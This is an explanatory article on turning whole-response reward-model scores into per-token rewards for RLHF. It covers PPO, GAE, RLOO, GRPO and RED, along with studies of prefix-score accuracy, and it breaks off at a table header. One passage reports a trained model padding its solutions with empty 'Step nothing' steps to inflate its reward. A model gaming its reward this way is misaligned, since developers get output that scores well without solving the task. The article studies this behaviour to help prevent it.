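# Per-token rewards extracted from reward models trained on whole responses

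## Why does a language model in training usually get one reward per response?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's preferences between its answers. OpenAI made it widely known with InstructGPT, a family of assistants built on GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in three steps. First, contractors write sample answers, and the developers fine-tune a pretrained model on them. Next, contractors rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a separate network, the reward model, on the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher under the reward model.

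The reward model gives one number for a finished answer. The language model generates that answer as hundreds of tokens, and the training algorithm has to make each token more or less likely. Researchers have proposed several ways to get a reward for each token from the same reward model, without collecting new labels.

### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws the end token, which marks the response as finished.

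*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in terms of the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning. The state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The action is the next token. The policy, the rule that picks actions, is the language model. The next state is always the old prefix plus the chosen token. This makes the result of each action certain, whereas a robot that moves its arm may find that the cup has slipped. Apart from any immediate reward, the value of choosing a token is therefore the value of the longer prefix.

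Another common but coarser description, used by Ouyang and colleagues, treats the whole response as a single action. The environment presents a prompt, takes in a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. This is called a bandit problem, after the slot machine that pays out once per pull. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that the bandit view leaves no room for feedback on individual tokens. One argument for the bandit view is that people prefer one whole answer to another, and the merit of a token in the middle depends on what comes after it.

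### What the reward model learns

The reward model starts as a pretrained transformer, the same kind of network as the language model. A transformer computes a vector, called the hidden state, for each token position, and a language model's last layer turns that vector into probabilities over the vocabulary. Ouyang and colleagues removed this last layer and trained the network to output a single number. The usual replacement is a scalar head, a linear layer that maps one hidden state to one number.

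The training data are pairs. For a prompt $x$ there is a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, ties the probability of that preference to the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The gap is the log odds of the preference, which is how *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) defines the training target. Developers fit the network by minimizing the negative logarithm of this probability over all pairs:

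$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of those scores doesn't change the loss, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero point by shifting the scale so that the sample answers written by contractors had an average score of zero.

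A language model usually gets one reward per response because reward models are trained on people's comparisons of whole responses. A contractor who ranks four to nine responses to a prompt produces 6 to 36 comparisons, but none of them shows which sentence decided the preference. Labeling smaller parts of each response would take much more work. Even whole-response comparisons are noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models were about 70% accurate at predicting the preferences of contractors whose rankings were not used in training. Any method that divides the final score among tokens therefore starts from an uncertain score.

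### A number at every position

To score a response, the software uses the scalar head's output at only one token. In the reference code from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the model passes the hidden state at the last non-padding token, normally the end token, through the head. The loss depends only on the resulting scores for the preferred and rejected responses.

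The network still computes a hidden state at every position. In transformers of this type, a causal mask stops each position from drawing on later ones, so the hidden state at token 40 is the same whether the response stops there or runs on for another 360 tokens. Running the reward model once over a 400-token response and applying the scalar head at every position therefore gives 400 numbers, called prefix scores. The fortieth is exactly what the model would output at the last token of the 40-token prefix on its own. Computing all 400 takes very little compute beyond the pass that produces the final score.

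It is less clear whether the outputs at earlier tokens are useful. Training does shape the intermediate representations at those tokens, because the end token draws on them through the network's attention layers. But the scalar head's outputs there never enter the loss, so no training signal pushes them towards any particular value. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a detailed account of one RLHF implementation on a summarization task, calls the outputs before the end token non-valid and reports that they were almost always negative for every policy and reward model examined. The sign alone is little evidence either way, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Treating these outputs as non-valid leads to the standard practice of discarding every output except the last.

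### From one score to an update for every token

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, works on a list of rewards with one entry per token. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write the list out. With $s_t$ for the prefix before token $y_t$, and $T$ for the position of the last token:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \quad \text{for } t < T$$

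$$r_T = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_T \mid s_T)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_T \mid s_T)} + r(x,y)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before reinforcement learning began. The logarithm is positive where the new model makes a token more probable than the old one did, so the term penalizes drifting away from the old model. It is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Ivison and colleagues set the weight $\beta$ to 0.05 in most of their experiments.

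Strictly speaking, every token gets a reward, because the KL penalty applies at each one. But Chan and colleagues point out that this penalty carries no information about how to raise the reward model's score; it only restrains the policy. The score arrives once, at the end of the response. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a reward sparse, and call a reward dense if it arrives at many or all steps.

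PPO turns a sparse reward into a separate update for each token. For example, a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the response has four tokens: "It", "is", "Canberra" and the end token. The reward model scores the response 1.0. With the KL penalties set to zero, the token rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. A token's reward-to-go is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end, which is 1 for all four tokens. This sum leaves out earlier rewards because a token cannot influence them, but it doesn't distinguish between tokens when the whole reward comes at the end.

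PPO distinguishes between tokens using another network, the value model or critic, which predicts the reward-to-go from a prefix. The value model usually has the same architecture as the reward model, and both Ouyang and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues started it as a copy of the reward model. But it is trained differently. During reinforcement learning, developers fit its prediction at every response token to the reward-to-go that the current policy obtained. For example, it might predict 0.4 from the prompt alone, still 0.4 after "It", 0.5 after "is" and 0.9 after "Canberra".

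The advantage of a token is how much better things turned out than the value model expected. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less so, within a cap on how far one batch can move the policy. One estimate of the advantage is the reward-to-go minus the prediction. It relies on what actually happened, and so it also absorbs all the luck in the rest of the response. Another is the one-step error, which compares the predictions just before and just after the token:

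$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

After the end token there is nothing left to predict, and $V$ counts as zero. The one-step error isolates the token's own effect, but it inherits every mistake of the value model. Generalized advantage estimation, from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), blends the two estimates by adding up later errors with shrinking weights:

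$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The general formula also has a discount factor for distant rewards, which RLHF practice normally sets to 1. At $\lambda = 0$ only the one-step error remains, and at $\lambda = 1$ the sum equals the reward-to-go minus the prediction. For the Canberra example:

| Token | Reward | Prediction before the token | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
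|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| is | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| Canberra | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| end token | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

At $\lambda = 0$, "Canberra", the word that answers the question, gets most of the credit. At $\lambda = 0.95$, which Lambert describes as a common default and which Ivison and colleagues used, "It" gets slightly more credit than "Canberra", because an early token also gets credit for later rises in the predicted score. At this setting, a prediction error fifty tokens later has a weight of about 0.08, and one a hundred tokens later has a weight of 0.006. The final score therefore affects the updates for the opening tokens of a 500-token answer almost entirely through the value model's predictions. If those predictions are poor, the updates have little to do with the score.

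The value model also takes a lot of memory and compute, since it is typically about as large as the policy, and Lambert notes that research has not established best practices for training one from a language model. Two popular algorithms don't use a value model. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) advocated as a simpler alternative to PPO, draws several responses to the same prompt and subtracts from each score the average score of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the whole group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four responses to the Australia question score 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0, the best one gets an advantage of 0.8 under RLOO and 1.6 under GRPO. Under either algorithm, every token in that response gets the same advantage,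 including both "It" and "Canberra".

Uniform credit is correct on average. Responses such as "It is Sydney" also begin with "It", and they get negative advantages. Over enough samples, the increases and decreases in the probability of "It" largely cancel, while those for "Canberra" and "Sydney" do not. Lambert gives the mathematical version: a baseline that does not depend on the chosen action leaves the expected update unchanged, and RLOO's baseline meets that condition exactly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, however, biases the update towards prompts on which the scores hardly differ. Uniform credit also makes updates noisier, which can be remedied with more samples.

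### The credit assignment problem

Working out which of many actions led to a delayed reward is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as responses get longer. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) puts a typical response in early RLHF at around 500 tokens, and solutions to hard competition mathematics at 10,000 to more than 30,000. The reward for those solutions tends to come from checking the answer, not from a reward model. Zhang considers a single advantage for the whole response a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses. The survey counts 56 papers with new credit assignment methods for language models between January 2024 and July 2026.

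PPO's value model already addresses this problem, but it has to learn the value of prefixes during the training run, from the same sparse scores. The reward model is trained on human comparisons before the run begins, and the standard set-up uses only one number from each of its passes. There are two ways to extract per-token rewards from it. One is to read its score at each prefix, usually taking the change from one token to the next as the token's reward. The other is attribution, which keeps only the score at the end token and splits it according to an estimate of how much each token contributed. Chan and colleagues use the reward model's attention weights for this, and other researchers use Shapley values or gradients. Prefix scores come from positions where training never constrained the output. Attribution starts from a score that training did constrain, but the way it divides that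 score among the tokens is debatable.

Process reward models also score intermediate points of a response, but they learn from labels that people or automatic procedures assign to individual reasoning steps. Prefix scores and attribution don't need step labels because both use a reward model trained only on comparisons between complete responses.

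## How are prefix scores turned into token rewards?

The simplest method rewards each token with the change in the reward model's score when that token is added. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), short for reward redistribution, develops this method for RLHF and was presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. Its opening example asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the response begins with "Yes" and scores 0.8. In the usual set-up, the end token receives all of the 0.8 and "Yes" gets nothing, although that word settles the answer.

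### The algorithm

RED comes in after the policy has written a response and before PPO computes any advantages. The software runs the frozen reward model once over the prompt and the response, and applies the scalar head at every position. Write $f_t$ for the prefix score after token $t$, and $f_0$ for the score of the bare prompt. The score at the end token, $f_T$, is the ordinary final score $r(x,y)$. The software then subtracts neighboring scores:

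$$d_t = f_t - f_{t-1}$$

A token that raises the score gets a positive reward, and one that lowers it gets a negative reward.

The next step mixes these differences with the sparse reward, using a weight $\beta_c$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat r_t = \beta_c\, d_t + (1-\beta_c)\, r_t^{\text{sparse}}$$

Here $r_t^{\text{sparse}}$ is $f_T$ at the end token and zero everywhere else. Setting $\beta_c = 0$ gives ordinary RLHF, and $\beta_c = 1$ uses only the differences. Li and colleagues took the idea of mixing from Chan and colleagues. They set $\beta_c$ to 1 except when summarizing Reddit posts with LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5, two of their three base models, where they used 0.5.

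Last, the software subtracts the usual KL penalty at each token and passes the resulting list of rewards to the reinforcement learning algorithm in place of the standard list. Li and colleagues tried this with both PPO and RLOO.

Li and colleagues reuse the reward model's existing scalar head, and they state that the model needs no retraining or modification.

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) gives the same formula under the name R3HF and states the assumption that a reward model trained on whole responses can implicitly evaluate the quality of a partial one. The method's arithmetic holds even if this assumption is false.

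### What the rewards add up to

Adding up the differences over a whole response gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t = (f_1 - f_0) + (f_2 - f_1) + \dots + (f_T - f_{T-1}) = f_T - f_0$$

The sum of the token rewards contains every prefix score between the first and the last once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these scores cancel. This telescoping sum leaves the final score minus the score of the prompt alone.

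The token rewards sum to the original score minus the prompt's score, $f_0$, although the introduction to *RED* describes them as summing to the original score. $f_0$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every response to that prompt, and Li and colleagues use this to argue that RED leaves the best policy unchanged. With mixing, the total becomes $f_T - \beta_c f_0$. Li and colleagues also tested a variant that restores the original total by spreading $f_0$ evenly over the response tokens, but it performed worse than plain RED.

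The cancellation requires a discount factor of 1, which Li and colleagues used. With any smaller factor, $f_t$ would appear in the sum with two different weights and would not fully cancel.

Taking the difference in scores also works over any stretch of the response. The reward-to-go from token $t$ is $f_T - f_{t-1}$, and the rewards within a sentence add up to the score at its end minus the score just before it began. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), which uses the same per-token difference, suggests summing the rewards over longer chunks because a single token's reward may be too noisy.

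### A worked example

Take the four-token response "It is Canberra" again, this time with a final score of 2.0 and invented scores at the earlier positions.

| Token | Prefix score | Reward, $\beta_c = 1$ | Reward, $\beta_c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (bare prompt) | −0.5 | | |
| It | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| is | −1.2 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| Canberra | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| end token | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.20 |
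| Sum | | 2.5 | 2.25 |

With $\beta_c = 1$, the token rewards sum to 2.5 (2.0 minus −0.5). The end token gets 2.4, and the three words share the remaining 0.1. The reward for "Canberra" is no larger than the reward for "It". A jump like this at the end token is quite possible in a real model, because the loss constrained the scalar head only at that position. When it happens, RED's reward is close to the sparse reward, plus positive and negative rewards on the earlier tokens that nearly cancel.

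Real scores can look different. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* prints the scores that a one-billion-parameter reward model gave to a summary of a Reddit post. The summary starts with "Been with GF for" and ends with "leave me alone?". The score is −4.87 after the first token and still −4.63 after "leave". It then climbs to −3.93, −1.83, 0.24 and 0.65 over the last four tokens. RED would give 0.70 to "me", 2.10 to "alone", 2.07 to the question mark and only 0.41 to the end token. Together, those four tokens would get 5.28 of the 5.52 points that the score gains after the first token. The word "for", near the beginning, would get −2.05.

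In this summary, most of the credit goes to the closing words and little to the end token. Whether the credit goes to the closing words or the end token, the opening of the response gets almost no net reward, although RED was meant to assign reward to tokens like the "Yes" in the Disney example.

### Why not reward each token with its prefix score?

If each token's reward were its raw prefix score, without the subtraction, the total reward would depend on the length of the response. With a score that stays around 0.5 throughout, a response of 100 tokens would total 50, and a response of 400 tokens that is no better would total 200, so the policy would get more reward by continuing. With differencing, the total for each response is $f_T - f_0$.

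Negative scores create the opposite incentive, since each further token lowers the policy's total reward and stopping early keeps it higher. The eleven scores printed for the Reddit summary add up to about −43, although its final score is positive.

The training data do not determine which of the two incentives the policy faces, because adding a constant $b$ to all the scores for a prompt leaves the reward model's loss unchanged. The constant adds $Tb$ to the sum of the raw scores over a response of $T$ tokens, which changes how much the policy gains or loses by writing another token, but it cancels when the rewards are differences between scores.

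Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, showed that using raw scores as rewards can severely harm training. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. With a reward only for correct final answers, the model solved 30.58% of the test problems in the MATH benchmark. When they added the scores of a process reward model, which rated each reasoning step, accuracy fell to 11.16% after one pass through the training data. The model had learned to pad its solutions with steps such as "Step nothing", which the process reward model scored at 0.13. One padded solution received a total reward of 146.42, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

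Common remedies for excess length didn't reliably help. Gao and colleagues artificially padded correct solutions and found that subtracting a fixed penalty per step, or normalizing the rewards by length, could still give a padded version a higher reward than the original. Using the differences between neighboring step scores brought accuracy in training back to 30.68%. Also capping high step scores raised it to 31.44%.

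This experiment is evidence for keeping the total reward bounded, but it supports RED only indirectly. The process reward model learned from labels on individual steps, and the subtraction runs in the opposite direction from RED's, with each step getting its own score minus the next step's. The rewards therefore add up to the first step's score, whereas RED's add up to the final score minus the prompt's. Subtraction also did little more than undo the damage, since 30.68% is barely above what the model reached without any step scores.

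The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists meaningless repetition and too few steps as ways models exploit their rewards. Differencing removes only the reward for length itself. If the final score favors long answers, the policy will still learn to write them.

### Implementation

RED adds almost no computation to training. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the scalar head takes a few thousand multiplications per token, while the transformer pass that training already requires takes billions. RED does require access to the reward model's output at every position. If an outside service returns only one number per response, the developer has to submit every prefix separately to get prefix scores.

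The policy and the reward model also need to share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Otherwise the reward model's positions don't correspond to the policy's actions. If the policy writes "Canberra" as one token and the reward model splits it into two, there are two rewards for one action. The easiest way to share a tokenizer is to build the reward model from the same model the policy starts from, as *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* does.

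When the policy and reward model use different tokenizers, developers can match tokens by the characters they cover. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) does this for a different per-token signal, the log-probability that a second language model assigns to the response. If a token of the second model lies entirely inside a policy token, as "ness" lies inside "happiness", the policy token receives its whole value. If it spans several policy tokens, they split its value in fractions that sum to one. This preserves the total for the response, whereas averaging the values would make the total depend on how finely each tokenizer splits the text. Differenced prefix scores also sum to a total for the response, so the same rule would work for them, though the fractions would be a guess about which part of the token produced the reward.

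A coarser option is to reward only the ends of sentences. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) records which characters each policy token covers and uses that record to find the token at each sentence boundary. This works even when the tokenizer merges characters on either side of the boundary into one token.

Even if the policy and reward model share a tokenizer, rewards can end up on the wrong tokens when the software passes the response as text. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* explains that decoding tokens into text and encoding the text again can produce different tokens. A policy might generate "Can" and "berra" separately where the tokenizer would normally use a single token, and every later reward would then be off by one position. Passing the token IDs to the reward model unchanged avoids this.

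Off-by-one errors are also easy to make at the boundary between prompt and response. The reward for the first response token depends on the score at the last prompt token, so the software has to keep that position. The pseudocode from Li and colleagues runs the subtraction over the prompt and response together, so an implementation has to mask out the differences within the prompt, which don't correspond to anything the policy did. Adding the KL penalty can cause another off-by-one error, because the prefix score that includes a token is at that token's position, while the language model's probability for the token comes from the position before.

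The rewards have to stop at the end token because software that processes responses in batches adds padding tokens to the shorter ones, and the scalar head produces numbers for those too.

Some responses hit the length limit before producing an end token. Lambert warns that reward models score such responses unpredictably, and recommends scoring only at the end token and penalizing responses that run too long. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes giving responses without an end token a fixed score of −1. A developer who combines this rule with RED has to substitute −1 for $f_T$ before subtracting. Otherwise the rewards add up to the scalar head's output at the cut-off minus the prompt's score.

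### Two reward models at once

Li and colleagues also applied RED to a task with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, both trained on pairwise comparisons. They call the harm model a cost model because a higher score means a more harmful response. For each model, the software subtracts the previous prefix's score from the current one, so each token gets a helpfulness reward and a harm cost.

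One way to combine a helpfulness model and a harm model is to subtract a token's change in harm score from its change in helpfulness score and halve the result. A token that raises the helpfulness score by 0.6 and the harm score by 0.9 then gets −0.15. Combining the two models' scores for each prefix first, then subtracting the previous prefix's combined score, would give the same result because every step only adds or subtracts scores with fixed weights.

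The alternative keeps the two signals apart for longer. A second value model predicts the harm costs still to come, and PPO computes one advantage from the rewards, $A_t^{r}$, and another from the costs, $A_t^{c}$. The update uses

$$A_t = A_t^{r} - \lambda_c A_t^{c}$$

The multiplier $\lambda_c$ sets how heavily harm counts, and the training procedure adjusts it during the run. It is distinct from the $\lambda$ of generalized advantage estimation.

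*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) also keeps several rewards separate at the token level, but without prefix scores. It estimates how relevant each token is to each reward, then spreads part of that reward's advantage over the response in proportion to relevance and the rest evenly. The weights average to one, so this step moves credit between tokens without changing a response's total for any reward. It then adds the rewards together at each token.

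## Do prefix scores mean anything if only complete responses were trained?

The differences between successive prefix scores sum to the final score minus the prompt's score, whatever the intermediate scores are. The scalar head's output for an unfinished response could measure either of two quantities, and which one it measures determines whether these differences assign reward to the right tokens.

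One is the expected final score, which is the average score of the complete responses that the policy $\pi$ would go on to write from this prefix:

$$V^{\pi}(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r(x,y) \mid x, y_{\le t} \,\big]$$

The other is the quality of the text as if it stopped there, which is the score of the prefix with an end token placed directly after it:

$$S(x, y_{\le t}) = r(x,\, y_{\le t} + \text{end token})$$

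In the example about Australia's capital, "It is" has the same expected final score as "It" if the language model is equally likely to reach "Canberra" from either, but "It is" is useless as a finished answer. A prefix's expected final score can also be lower than its score as a finished answer. This happens when the language model tends to follow a correct first paragraph with a second one full of errors.

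RED would assign different rewards depending on whether a prefix's score predicts the final score or rates the prefix as if the response had stopped there. In the first case, a token is rewarded only for changing the expected final score, so a filler word gets about zero. In the second, a word that opens a new clause gets a negative reward and the word that completes it gets a positive one, even when the response is going as it should.

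The expected final score also depends on which policy writes the rest of the response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* notes that this score shifts as the policy changes during reinforcement learning. A frozen reward model can't adjust to that shift, so its prefix scores could at best reflect the continuations in its training data. They may also measure neither quantity.

### What the training loss leaves open

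Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses can give any prefix any score. The paper studies reward-guided decoding, in which the language model stays frozen and the decoding algorithm chooses each next token partly by how the reward model scores the prefix ending in that token.

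The proof counts equations and unknowns. It writes the score of a prefix as a sum of token rewards $\rho$:

$$r(x, y_{\le t}) = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \rho(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Training on complete responses constrains the prefix score only at the last token. A 400-token response therefore gives one equation for 400 unknown per-token rewards. Responses that begin with the same words share some of these unknowns, but each complete response has its own last-token reward, which can be adjusted to produce the required total whatever the earlier rewards are.

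The result also follows because the loss does not depend on prefix scores.

Rashid and colleagues describe a reward model that gives every prefix a score of zero and every complete response its proper score. In reward-guided decoding, every candidate token then gets the same bonus until the last one, so the language model writes almost as if there were no reward model. RED would give the whole final score to the end token and zero to every other token. This is the same as ordinary RLHF, so this reward model would not harm RED. But the theorem also allows prefix scores that change by several points at every token, and those would add noise to every update.

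The theorem is about functions that minimize the loss, but a trained network computes all its scores with one set of weights, so they can't vary independently. The theorem's argument would also imply that training leaves the score of every new complete response unconstrained, yet reward models rank unseen pairs well above chance. They generalize to new complete responses, and they may generalize to prefixes too.

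The hidden states at earlier tokens must hold some information about quality, since the end token draws on them. But the network may combine that information only at the end token. The direction in the hidden state that the reward head measures could then represent something quite different at an earlier token, such as "is".

### Accuracy halfway through a response

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, published in April 2026, has the largest set of measurements. It covers seven ordinary reward models, all built on causal decoders (transformers with a causal mask). They were trained on 90% of Skywork-Reward-Preference, a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs, and tested on the other 10%. Middle-token accuracy is how often the preferred response scores higher when the head is read halfway through each response. The last column is the square root of the reported mean squared change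 in score from one token to the next.

| Base model | Accuracy at the final token | Middle-token accuracy | Typical change per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 1.0 |

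For reward models of up to 8 billion parameters trained only on complete responses, the score halfway through a response is about as accurate as random guessing. Models trained to score prefixes reached up to 88.9% on the same test, so the first halves contain the necessary information.

The 60.1% for the two largest models is too far from 50% to be luck on roughly 8,000 pairs. Size may be the reason, but these two models also trained with batches of 16 pairs instead of 32, and so received about twice as many updates from the same data. Accuracy on complete responses does not seem to explain the difference, since the Llama model comes within a point of the largest Qwen models at the final token but is still near chance in the middle.

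The same work also trained Llama 3.1 8B on each of three preference datasets and tested each model on all three. Middle-token accuracy ranged from 48.9% to 53.8% across the nine combinations. The baseline trained and tested on the Skywork data scored 53.4% in this experiment and 51.1% in the main results, so a two-point difference between models of this kind means little.

The changes in the last column are the token rewards that RED would give. In the Llama model, they are typically about 3 points up or down, while a 2-point gap between complete responses already means an 88% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred. A single token can therefore receive a reward as large as the difference between a good answer and a bad one, even though scores at the halfway point barely distinguish the two.

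Rashid and colleagues divided 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts into four equal groups. They cut the summaries in three groups to 25%, 50% and 75% of their length and left the fourth group whole. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair or declared a tie. When ties were excluded, the preferences of a reward model trained on whole responses matched the people's choices 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on the cut summaries, and 80% of the time on the complete ones. This is weak evidence because there were only about ten pairs at each length, and random guessing would match at least eight choices out of ten about one time in twenty.

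### The jump at the end token

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, scores before the end token were almost always negative. The developers shift each reward model's scores so that human-written reference summaries average zero, so a score of −5 in the middle of a summary is 5 points below the reference summaries' average.

This pattern is hard to reconcile with the first reading. An expected final score already accounts for everything predictable about the rest of the response, so its changes should average zero over many responses from the same policy. If a policy regularly finishes with positive scores, its expected final score should be positive on average from the first token on. So scores that start low and reliably rise at the end are not expectations of the final score.

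The scores fit the second reading better, since a summary that stops after four words is bad. In the summary that begins "Been with GF for", the score is lower after "with" (−5.85) and "for" (−7.04), where a sentence can't end, than after "GF" (−4.99). The rise over the closing words also fits, since the text already looks finished there. But this is one summary, and a constant offset between the end token and all other positions would also produce negative scores followed by a higher one. The loss permits such an offset because it compares end-token scores only with each other.

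Part of the jump in score at the end token may reflect real information, because until the response ends, the language model could still add a mistake or supply a missing fact. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* gives this explanation for the large jumps that often remain at the end token even in models trained to predict their final score from prefixes. However, jumps with this cause should be upward in some responses and downward in others, and should average to zero.

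Sentence-by-sentence scores don't fit either reading well. In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tracked how the score of a Llama-3-based reward model changed over responses to 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing assistants, and printed two of the responses in full. In one, an explanation of variance, the score falls by 6.13 at a sentence that ends with "the following formula:" and rises by 4.12 when the explanation of the symbols begins. An answer that stopped at that colon would indeed be poor, but in the other response the line "Example:" raises the score by 3.05, and an answer that stopped there would be no better.

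Both responses also break off mid-sentence, and the unfinished fragments bring two of the largest gains, 4.47 and 3.71. Qiu and colleagues explain such changes by the content, for instance as a reward for starting to work through a calculation. Selection may also contribute, because the two responses were chosen for having the highest final scores among many samples, which favors responses whose score happened to rise at the end.

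### Prefix scores compared with the model's own final score

Other measurements compare a reward model's score for a prefix with its score for the finished response, rather than with human preferences. They come from attempts to reduce the compute that Best-of-N sampling uses. This method generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward score. If early scores predicted final ones, the software could stop generating poor candidates early.

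Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) report in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that the scores of partial responses correlated substantially with the scores of the complete responses. They sampled 1,000 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to one prompt asking how to hack into a bank account, and scored each with a reward model built on Mistral 7B, once after 256 tokens and once at the end. The response with the highest final score, 8.19, had scored 2.92 after 256 tokens. Stopping every response that scored below 2.92 at that point would have kept that response and saved about 85.5% of the tokens.

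This prompt is a favorable case because its responses split within a few words into refusals and instructions for burglary. Sun and colleagues expect the correlation to vary from prompt to prompt. But their decoding method also worked on AlpacaFarm's general instructions. It starts far more responses than the processor's memory could hold if all were completed, and discards the lowest-scoring fraction whenever memory runs short. With Llama-3-8B and the Mistral reward model, it reached final scores on one processor that Best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 processors to reach.

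Discarding responses at random would have been very unlikely to produce this result, since the remaining responses would be no better on average than an ordinary batch of the same size. The early scores must therefore have contained information about the final ones. In a test with another reward model, GPT-4-Turbo compared the texts themselves and preferred the method's output to that of Best-of-120 in 66% of cases, averaged over three language models.

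Qiu and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the previous paper, reached the opposite conclusion. They generated several responses of up to 192 tokens to one AlpacaFarm prompt and scored them with a reward model built on LLaMA 7B. They plotted the score at one third of each response's length against the final score and found "barely any correlation". They give no correlation coefficient in their discussion.

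Qiu and colleagues also tested an idea from Cascade Reward Sampling, a decoding method from 2024. The method scores prefixes only where a unit of meaning seems to be complete, judging this by the language model's uncertainty about the next token. It assumes that a prefix with a high score at such a point leads to a high-scoring response. The scores of these prefixes correlated slightly more with the final score than those of prefixes cut at exactly one third, but the correlation was still very weak. They add that the original experiments only covered responses of up to 128 tokens. With similar amounts of computation, GPT-4 preferred the output of Cascade Reward Sampling to that of Best-of-N in 51.0% of cases at a limit of 192 tokens and 49.7% at 384.

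*TreeBoN* is a tree search that repeatedly extends the most promising prefixes and drops the others. When an ordinary reward model chose the prefixes, the search won between 50.5% and 53.0% of comparisons with Best-of-N, depending on the length limit, with an error of about 3 points, so prefix scores gave it no clear advantage. The scores may still have been slightly useful, because a search that drops branches at random ends up with many near-copies of a few openings and would probably lose to Best-of-N.

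*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb et al., 2025) reports the highest correlations. The authors generated responses of up to 128 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B for 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, and scored them after every block of 32 tokens. The Pearson correlation with the final score rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Kendall's rank correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.84, so the early score put about 71% of pairs of responses in their final order after one block and 92% after three. The authors call their scorer a process reward model, but it is a general-purpose model fine-tuned on human preference data, and the paper mentions no step labels.

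Choosing blocks by these scores also improved the responses, as judged by GPT-4.1. With 30 candidates for each block, the responses beat the language model's ordinary output on 76% of HH-RLHF prompts. Best-of-30, which generates the same number of tokens but scores only finished responses, beat it on 69%.

### Why the measurements disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Work | Reward model | Prefix | Compared with | Same prompt? | Result |
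|---|---|---|---|---|---|
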